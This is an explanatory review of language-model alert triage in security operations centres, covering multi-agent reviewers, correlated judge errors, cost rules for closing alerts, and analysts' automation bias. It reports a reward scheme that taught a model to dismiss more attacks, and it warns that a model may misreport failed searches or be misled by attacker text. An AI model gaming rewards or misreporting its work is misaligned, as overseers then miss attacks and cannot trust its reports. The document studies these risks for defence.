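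The Strategist's instructions may explain much of the rest. They state that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, and that a search that finds nothing is not evidence that the activity is harmless. They also state that in scanning attacks, the alert itself may contain the only clue, such as a suspicious web address or the name of an attacker's tool. They tell the Strategist to lean towards escalating when it sees such a clue, even if its searches find little else.

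This advice suits a test in which nearly all the attacks are web scans. Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions on 170 separate alerts, but those alerts came from the same simulated company. It would be useful to give Direct-Prompt the same advice and see how much of the gap remained, but the published role tests don't include this comparison.

### Other models and a second network

AIDA's results depend heavily on the model. Tsegai and colleagues ran the full system with five open models on the same 300 alerts. The counts again follow from the published scores:

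| Model | Attacks caught (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54 | 31 | 0.777 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 30 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 43 | 0.098 |

Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's score and beat models up to 13 times its size. Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54 attacks, so dividing the work among several roles can't make up for a model that performs each role badly. Further rounds didn't reliably help. They corrected seven of GPT-OSS 120B's answers without making any correct ones wrong, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and made 33 correct ones wrong. AIDA appears to have no published results with the leading models of late 2026.

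The second test used another simulated company, with attacks that included password cracking and data theft. About 20 of the 337 alerts came from attacks. AIDA's F1 was 0.927, and the Judge correctly reversed seven more decisions that had labeled mail logins as attacks. AIDA missed one attack, but with so few attack alerts, its true recall could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%.

The missed attack shows that reviewers can repeat the first model's mistake when they see only the evidence it found. The attacker was guessing the names of folders on a web server, and each guess used a different web address. The Strategist searched for one of those addresses and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw only that alert and agreed to dismiss it. A search for the attacker's machine would probably have shown the other guesses, but the Adversary can't run searches, and neither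 it nor the Judge requested another one.

### Two other ways to divide the work

CORTEX divides triage by type of evidence. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, describe four stages:

1. An orchestrator manages the process.
2. A second agent, which is a language model with a particular role, matches the alert to one or more of seven investigation procedures.
3. Specialised agents follow those procedures and query the company's systems.
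4. A final agent combines their findings into a report.

If any procedure calls for escalation, the system escalates the alert. The test used alerts from real SOCs, mostly about logins, accounts and file access instead of network flows:

| System | F1 for alerts that need action | False-positive rate | Tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 28 s |
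| One model with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 152 s |

False positives fell even though any single procedure can escalate an alert. If seven procedures each raised false alarms on 5% of benign alerts and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 30% of those alerts. CORTEX avoids much of this risk by running only the relevant procedures, which have specific conditions. For example, one checks for logins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them.

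These conditions may account for much of the improvement, but Wei and colleagues didn't test the parts of CORTEX separately. Their definition of the false-positive rate is also unclear. They define it as a rate among alerts that the system called non-actionable, but errors among those alerts would normally be missed attacks. They don't report recall, so the results don't show how many real attacks CORTEX dismissed.

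Zloof and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to generate questions about network alerts. When the model proposes a verdict, a Critique Agent checks whether the evidence supports it. If it doesn't, the agent rejects the verdict and the investigation continues, with no limit on the number of steps.

They compared this process with a single-step decision from the same initial evidence:

| Alerts | F1, one step | F1, full process | False-positive rate, one step → full process |
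|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA 2000, multi-stage attack | 0.637 | 0.896 | 9.4% → 4.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, DDoS | 0.663 | 0.869 | 9.5% → 3.2% |
| CICDDoS2019, DDoS | 0.647 | 0.854 | 10.0% → 3.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Ares botnet | 0.777 | 0.862 | 6.0% → 2.2% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, infiltration | 0.515 | 0.731 | 6.4% → 3.4% |

Unlike AIDA's review, the full process both caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms on every set. But Zloof and colleagues don't report how often the Critique Agent rejected a verdict, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from that agent.

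Other results suggest that the reviewer can't make up for a poor first investigation. Before training, Qwen3-4B with the same Critique Agent had an F1 of 0.236 on the 2018 DDoS alerts and wrongly flagged 60% of the benign ones. GPT-5-mini scored 0.701 in the same role. As with AIDA, the quality of the first investigation mattered most.

### When reviewers make different mistakes

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to create a second reviewer, but it may not make the errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by having language models choose the better of two chatbot answers. On their main dataset, open models prompted in the same style shared no more errors than those prompted in different styles.

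A reviewer often helps more when it is a different model from the first. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. Two strong models from different companies may therefore still make the same mistakes.

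Hossain and colleagues found this problem in GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was 91–93% accurate, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, ρ was 0.56, which gives 3 / 2.12 = 1.4 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

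In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, pairing a leading model with a smaller open one made their errors more independent, with a correlation of only 0.07. If these values applied to triage and each reviewer missed 40% of attacks, 29% of all attacks would get past both reviewers at a correlation of 0.56, and 18% at 0.07. However, a weaker model usually makes more mistakes, so independence alone isn't a reason to choose it. A panel of 11 leading and open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

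Unlike those experiments, *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used network traffic, but it tested two conventional classifiers instead of language models. A random forest and a method that compares each flow with its nearest known examples rated the severity of 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15. The two methods work very differently, but both were wrong on the same 13.4% of records, 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

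McDonnell and colleagues' system chose the more severe rating when its two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers agreed on 90.6% of the records that the system still rated too low. A SOC that asks for human review only when its models disagree would miss these errors. The researchers attribute the shared errors to both classifiers having learned from the same records and used the same 30 fields.

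The best way to add a reviewer depends on the likely cause of the error. If the first model overinterprets the evidence, as in the mail-login case, the same model in a fresh context may be enough. A different model is more likely to correct a false belief, such as the claim that protocol 139 is NetBIOS. If the evidence is missing, neither helps, and the reviewer needs to run its own searches or use another source, such as login records when the first model has seen only network alerts. Four attacks in Illinois left no sign in the network alerts, so adding more models that read only those alerts could not have caught them.

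## Who should be allowed to close an alert: the model, a fixed rule or a person?

A fixed rule can close alerts about activity that the organisation has already identified, such as a scheduled backup. A model can close some of the others if a fixed policy limits which ones. Analysts who see a model's "benign" verdict tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, which makes human review a weaker safeguard.

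### When closing an alert costs less than reviewing it

Suppose that a review costs R, a missed attack costs M, and an alert has probability p of coming from an attack. If the analyst recognises every attack, escalating the alert costs R. Dismissing it costs nothing if the alert is harmless and M if it is not, which averages p × M. Closing the alert is therefore cheaper if:

p × M < R, or p < R / M

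If a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $200,000, to use illustrative figures, closing an alert without review is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is below 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Someone who closes an alert because it is "99% likely to be benign" accepts an average loss of $2,000 to save $20. A model that states its probability to two decimal places can't express a nonzero value as low as 0.01%.

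Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive almost the same limit, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), from the costs of a false positive and a false negative. They count the cost of a review only when the alert is harmless, which makes no practical difference when a missed attack is so expensive. But they assume that a missed attack costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, so their limit is 9.1%, about 900 times the limit in the $20 example. A team therefore has to estimate its own costs before using the rule.

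They tested the rule in a simulation on UNSW-NB15, with calibrated scores from conventional classifiers. Compared with escalating only when an uncalibrated score reaches 0.7, it reduced the cost of errors by orders of magnitude. No analysts took part, and the 0.7 threshold is an assumption about how they behave. The design also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a score between 0.45 and 0.55. At these costs, the safety rule can never change a decision, because the main rule already escalates every alert that scores above 9.1%.

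A 0.01% limit is hard to meet, even for AIDA, which sets a stricter standard for dismissing an alert than for escalating one. In the main test by Tsegai and colleagues, seven of the 1,017 alerts AIDA dismissed came from attacks. That is about 0.7%, or 69 times the limit. At the illustrative costs, each dismissal would save a $20 review but lose about $1,380 on average from missed attacks.

That share depends on how common attacks are. These estimates keep AIDA's error rates and change only the mix of alerts:

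| Share of alerts that come from attacks | Share of dismissed alerts that come from attacks | Compared with the 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (the test) | 0.69% | 69 times as high |
| 1% | 0.032% | 3 times as high |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | A third |
| 0.01% | 0.0003% | A thirtieth |

In the last row, a system that closed every alert unread would just meet the limit, so a very low share of attacks among dismissals may mean only that attacks are rare. The estimates also assume that AIDA would recognise other attacks as well as it did web scans, but it missed four of the five attack alerts from other stages. If it missed 80% of all attacks, the share of attacks among dismissals in the 0.1% row would rise to 0.08%, eight times the limit.

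Charging $200,000 for every missed alert can overstate the loss, because one attack can raise many alerts. A single web scan can raise a hundred, and an analyst who receives one of them may discover the whole scan. The cost should apply only to attacks for which no alert reaches a person, so a test should count those attacks separately.

An average can also hide large differences between types of alert. Because the rule applies to each alert, a SOC needs evidence for each type it wants to close automatically. To support a claim that less than 0.01% of the dismissed alerts of one type are attacks, analysts would have to review about 30,000 of them and find no attacks. At $20 per alert, that review would cost $600,000.

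### A model that removed false alarms and attacks together

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Jérémy Canale, November 2026) counts the attacks missed in a simulation when a model is allowed to close alerts. The simulation was based on Google's published descriptions of its systems and included 200 employees, 35 log sources, 26 types of attack, and harmless activity that resembled the attacks, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

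Ordinary software combined weak signals from about 420,000 events a day into about 85 alerts. A model then received each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background on the people and machines involved. If the model classified the alert as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

The detection software found 39 of the 73 attacks in one simulated period. An attack counts as erased if it no longer has any open alert:

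| Who may close alerts | False positives per day | Alerts with attack events that the model closed | Attacks erased (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | None | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 |

Without limits or search tools, the two models removed about 90% of the false positives but also 31–44% of the detected attacks. Search tools helped Gemini 4 keep three more attacks but added six false positives a day.

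Under the dismissal rule, Gemini 4 saved 44 unnecessary reviews, worth $880 at $20 each, but dismissed 12 attacks. That saves money only if a missed attack costs less than about $73. The simulation has about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company would. If attacks were a thousand times rarer and nothing else changed, the break-even cost would rise to about $73,000, still well below $200,000.

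The models misjudged real evidence rather than hallucinating events. Every event they cited was in the evidence they had received, so a program that checked those citations would have found nothing wrong with the closures.

### Letting a fixed policy decide first

Canale then built a complete pipeline in which fixed rules limit the model's authority:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to an analyst.
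2. Ordinary software gives every other alert a risk score from 0 to 1. Alerts with a score of at least 0.9 also go to an analyst, and the model never sees them.
3. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only by answering "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.
4. An analyst receives everything else.

Across three simulated worlds, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks (61%) and raised 17.8 false positives a day. The policy sent 102 of those attacks to analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 could have closed the alerts for the other 25 but closed none of them, so the pipeline kept every attack the software had found. The model also reduced false positives to 5.8 a day.

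Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open. The detection software links related people, machines and accounts, so one attack usually raises several alerts. This makes a wrong closure less likely to hide an attack, but it also gives analysts more to read. The pipeline opened 4.3 case files per detected attack, compared with 1.2 for conventional tuned rules.

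Even without the mistakes, erasing none of 25 attacks would be consistent with a true erasure rate of up to about 11%. After fixing the design, Canale generated three new worlds, and Gemini 4 erased four of the 23 attacks left to it in them. The pipeline kept 57% of all attacks in those worlds, again with 5.8 false positives a day.

Attacks of unfamiliar types were a much larger problem. Canale wrote ten of the attack types after tuning the detection rules. In the original three worlds, the pipeline found 14 of 81 attacks of these types (17%), compared with 113 of 128 (88%) of the types used for tuning. The model caused none of the 67 misses. Those attacks never raised an alert, so limits on closing alerts could not have prevented the misses.

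Better alerts also mattered more than the limits on closing. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks with alerts from a simpler detection method and 67% with alerts from the final one, and the number of false positives was the same. Across the three original worlds, the limits prevented four missed attacks but added 2.5 false positives a day. That is about three extra reviews per attack, which is still very little work to avoid missing one.

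The confidence requirement works only if the model's stated confidence reflects how often it is right. Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, to replace Gemini. Every training example stated a confidence of 0.9, so the model wrote 0.9 in every answer and always met the requirement for closing an alert. One version dismissed 15 of the 25 attacks left for it to judge. The commercial models were not well calibrated either. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of their probabilities, where lower is better) were 0.25 and 0.18, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

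Training can also teach a model to close too much. In some versions, Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Ignoring smaller rewards for citing the right events, the scheme was:

| Decision | Harmless alert | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the model's average reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it for review. Closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4, which is 4,000 times the limit in the $20 example. In all six training runs, the share of alerts from unfamiliar attack types that the model wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. Canale considers the reward a likely cause but could not test this directly. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results, and closing would still have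 earned more whenever p was below 0.15.

Text written by attackers can also mislead a model, which is another reason to limit what it may close.

The simulation probably makes correlation between systems look easier than it is, because every simulated system keeps logs with matching identifiers. In real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the pipelines detected red-team activity only once when limited to 100 false positives a day. Those records came from a single source, so there was little to correlate.

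### What a fixed rule can close by itself

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read why it closed an alert. It is the best choice when the team can describe the harmless activity precisely. A SOC manager told Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, that a language model kept reporting the company's nightly backups as data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers at night. A rule for such a backup could be:

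```
CLOSE the "large transfer" alert if ALL of these are true:
  source is bkp-01 and destination is nas-2
  start time is between 02:00 and 02:30
  size is below 1.5 times the largest of the last 30 nights
  today is before the rule's expiry date
```

The rule would still close the alert if an intruder on bkp-01 copied a normal amount of data to nas-2 at the right time. It would not close an alert about a transfer to any other machine, and when the rule expires, somebody has to check that the backup still runs as described.

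Closing a whole category of alerts is much riskier. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, all 433 alerts about successful mail logins were benign, but that result is still compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 0.7%, far above the 0.01% limit. Of the 276 alerts about encrypted connections, three came from attacks. A rule that closed every alert in that category would have been right 98.9% of the time but would have missed all three attack alerts.

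Narrow exceptions can remove many false positives. In Canale's simulation, one set of detection rules raised 4,310 false positives a day and found 69% of attacks. After the software learned which rules normally fired on which people and machines, and suppressed those combinations, the rules raised 62 false positives a day and still found 60% of attacks. However, the tuned rules found only 22% of the attack types that Canale added later. Exceptions reflect what the team knew when it wrote them, so a SOC has to retest them when its systems or the attacks change.

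### Giving the model a way to abstain

The system can use the model's own answers to estimate which cases are too difficult, and abstain when those answers conflict, so neither a person nor a rule has to identify these cases in advance. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) use this method in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* to plan recovery from a cyberattack. Their system does not label traffic or alerts, but the method could be applied to alert triage.

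At each stage of the recovery, the model proposes several actions, such as blocking a connection or repairing a program. It then predicts how much time the recovery would still need after each one. If the N predictions are T₁ to T_N, with an average of T̄, the consistency score is:

λ = exp(−(β / N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

The constant β sets how strongly disagreement lowers the score. With β at 0.5, predictions of 4, 5 and 6 hours give a score of 0.72, while predictions of 2, 5 and 11 hours give 0.0009. If the score is above a threshold, the system takes the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise, it abstains and gets outside feedback, either by asking an expert or by trying the best proposal in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. It adds the result to the prompt, and the model makes new proposals.

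To choose the threshold, the team collects past cases in which the chosen action was a hallucination, meaning here that it did not shorten the expected recovery. If the team has 99 such cases and wants to act on at most 5% of hallucinations, it sorts the 99 scores and uses the 95th lowest as the threshold. The score of a new hallucination is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions around those scores, and only five of them are above the threshold, so the system will act on it at most 5% of the time.

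The proof assumes that the old and new cases are independent and come from the same distribution. An attacker who changes methods, or a company that replaces its software, can break that assumption.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of the system's actions that are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are hallucinations. About ten of them would pass the threshold. If only 90 of the 800 sound proposals also passed, about one in ten of the actions taken would be wrong.

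In tests on incidents from four public datasets, Hammar and colleagues' method shortened recovery by up to 30% compared with leading 2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In triage, abstaining would mean sending the alert to a person or collecting more evidence, such as a packet capture. The proof works with any consistency score, so a team could have the model investigate each alert several times and use how well its answers agree as the score. The team would set the threshold using attack alerts that the model had wrongly marked for closing. To limit such closures to 0.01%, the team would need at least 9,999 of these alerts. With fewer, the method always abstains.

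Agreement between runs is also less informative when a model repeats its mistakes, as it did when three investigations voted in ALERT-BENCH. If runs agree on wrong answers as often as on right ones, a threshold strict enough to stop the wrong answers will send almost every alert to an analyst.

### Do analysts catch the model's mistakes?

Escalating an alert helps only if somebody reads it. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, cites a survey in which organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% unaddressed. The survey came from Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, but if a real SOC leaves close to that share unaddressed, alerts that a model escalates instead of dismissing will often get no review.

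Even when people review an alert, the model's answer affects how they judge it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated results while discounting information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or they had a more favourable view of AI.

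The best evidence from security work comes from Microsoft's trial of its own product, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails into malicious and non-malicious. The emails were real messages that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Reading network alerts is a different task, but it also requires people to pick out a few attacks from many harmless items.

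A control group of 52 analysts received the emails in random order and worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and received the emails it called malicious first. The remaining 59 got the same order but didn't know an AI had produced it.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly. To give analysts mistakes to catch, Bono reversed some verdicts and attached explanations that suited the emails. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labeled non-malicious and one harmless email labeled malicious.

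| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% agreed | 82% reached the same answer |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% made the same mistake | 48% made the same mistake |
| Non-malicious, correct | 86% agreed | 65% reached the same answer |
| Non-malicious, wrong | 46% missed the attack | 17% missed the attack |

Analysts who saw a false all-clear missed attacks 2.7 times as often as the control group. With one such email per person, that works out to about 26 of 56 analysts, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. A wrong "malicious" verdict had no statistically significant effect. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern in language models, which questioned a tool's false alarms more often than its false all-clears.

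Part of the difference may come from the order of the emails. The false all-clear always came after the first five, among emails that were nearly all harmless, while the control group could see the same email anywhere in the queue. The group with the same order but no verdicts could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the published comparison covers only the other two groups. The trial also can't show whether the verdict or its explanation misled the analysts, because they got both.

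Despite this, analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both results assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that nobody reviews the emails it calls non-malicious. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain in speed. If the agent had a precision and recall of 80%, and 20% of emails were malicious, analysts would find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute. With that accuracy, the analysts' recall was 0.70, compared with 0.79 in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance.

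Bono concludes that a SOC should let the agent close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. But the analysts who saw a false all-clear still caught 54% of those attacks, while closing the emails unread would catch none. The trial told participants that 95% of "non-malicious" verdicts were correct. Applying the published rates to 1,000 emails with that verdict gives these rough estimates:

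| Who reviews them | Attacks caught (of 50) | Harmless emails wrongly flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 27 | 133 |
| Analysts who see no verdict | 42 | 333 |

A thousand reviews with the verdict visible would find 27 attacks, or about one in every 37 reviews. Ignoring the time lost to wrongly flagged emails, closing the emails unread is better only if a missed attack matters less than the time needed for about 37 reviews. That might be true of bulk spam but not of an email that steals an administrator's password. Hiding the verdict would catch 15 more attacks but also produce 200 more false alarms, so it is worth doing mainly where a missed attack would be very harmful.

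Human review also takes longer. Canale simulated one SOC that acted on the model's verdicts automatically and another in which a person reviewed every alert. The automatic SOC contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes each. The SOC with human review contained 32 but took 28.7 minutes, and it needed 76 reviews a day, compared with six for the automatic one. Automatic action may still make sense for attacks that spread within minutes, if the team can easily reverse it.

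### What practitioners report

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. They rated five risks of language models, and in almost every interview overreliance was rated highest, above hallucination. The participants mainly feared that a tired or busy analyst would accept a wrong answer and miss an attack. One security chief said they had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

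Participants attributed overreliance to time pressure, exhaustion, limited experience and coherent explanations for wrong answers. Some also thought analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. One manager expected overreliance to develop gradually, with somebody skipping a review because the model works well, and skipping then becoming a habit without anyone deciding that it should. A few participants admitted they did not always check the model's output.

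Most participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms, which agrees with the dismissal rule when missed attacks are very harmful. But too many false alarms exhaust analysts, and participants gave exhaustion as one reason for overreliance on models. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought that models help junior staff the most. If both are right, the staff who benefit most from a model may not reliably catch its mistakes.

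These are opinions, and the researchers chose the five risks that participants rated. Many of the concerns were predictions about tools that the participants' SOCs had not yet deployed. The interviews help explain why people might stop checking, but the Microsoft trial gives a better idea of how many attacks they would miss.

A larger survey suggests that many teams would not notice. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, polled 536 practitioners, with sponsorship from companies including Google and Microsoft. In the full report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) writes that 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. About two-thirds had followed AI guidance in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% had done so more than 20 times.

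Only 37% of respondents were confident in AI triage without human involvement, and only 30% were confident that AI could confirm a real threat. Yet 45% measured success by savings in time and cost, while 25% tracked recall and 17% tracked the false-positive rate. A system that closes nearly every alert saves a lot of time, and a team that doesn't track recall could mistake this for success.

In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley recommends "verifying in proportion to what being wrong costs you," which is the dismissal rule in words. Under this rule, a quick look would be enough for a blocked connection to a test machine, but an unusual login to the payment system would need a full investigation, even if the model gave both the same probability.

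### What the analyst should see

A verdict and a fluent explanation give an analyst little to check. For an attack like the folder guessing that AIDA missed in its second test, a more useful display could look like this:

```
ALERT          Web server error, request from 203.0.113.9
CHECKED FACTS  The requested folder does not exist
SEARCHES       Same web address, last 24 hours: 1 record (this alert)
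               Firewall log for 203.0.113.9: FAILED, timed out
NOT SEARCHED   Other web requests from 203.0.113.9
UNKNOWN        Whether the company approved a scan today
RECORDS        Original log lines, with a link to each
PROPOSAL       Dismiss (hidden until the analyst gives a first answer)
```

The display clearly shows that the only record found was the alert itself and that nobody searched for other requests from the same machine. An analyst could run that search and find the other guesses. A summary such as "no related activity found" would hide this gap, as well as the difference between a search that returned nothing and one that failed.

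Ordinary software should list the searches from its own log, because a model might omit a failed search or report it as one that found nothing. The software can also produce much of the "not searched" list by comparing those searches with a checklist for that type of alert. The model can suggest other unknowns but may miss some. Antipov also argues that an analyst needs the original records and an honest list of what the investigation could not establish.

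Some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations and sources so that they could verify an answer. Others warned that sources are not always reliable and that a convincing explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Showing analysts the original records before the explanation addresses part of this concern, since they can form their own opinion first.

If closing an alert takes one click and escalating it requires a form, the extra effort will make analysts more likely to accept the model's dismissals, just as it discouraged corrections in the labelling experiment. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would remove that difference. No published trial appears to have tested such a display with network alerts. Thurner and colleagues propose a suitable experiment, in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure while researchers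 vary the reasoning, sources and confidence values shown to them.

### Checking the alerts that nobody reviewed

A SOC can measure precision from the alerts it escalates, but the attacks it missed are among the alerts it closed. It therefore has to send some closed alerts to analysts too. These should be chosen at random, and the analysts should not see the earlier verdict. If a SOC closes 20,000 alerts a day, a 1% sample means 200 reviews, or $4,000 a day at $20 each. At that rate, collecting 30,000 reviews would take 150 days.

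Planting known attacks gives an answer sooner. The team replays recorded attacks among normal activity and counts how many the system closes. If the system closes nine of 300, the miss rate is about 3%. The team can combine this rate with an estimate of how common attacks are to check whether the dismissals meet its limit. Canale recommends running simulated attacks every night, so that the effects of a change in the model, the rules or the network show up quickly.

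A random sample can reveal an attack that nobody thought of, but only if the attack is common enough to appear in the sample. Planted attacks measure rare events well, but the team can plant only what it already knows how to imitate. If the planted attacks resemble those used to tune the rules, the result will be too optimistic, as the drop from 88% to 17% in Canale's simulation suggests.
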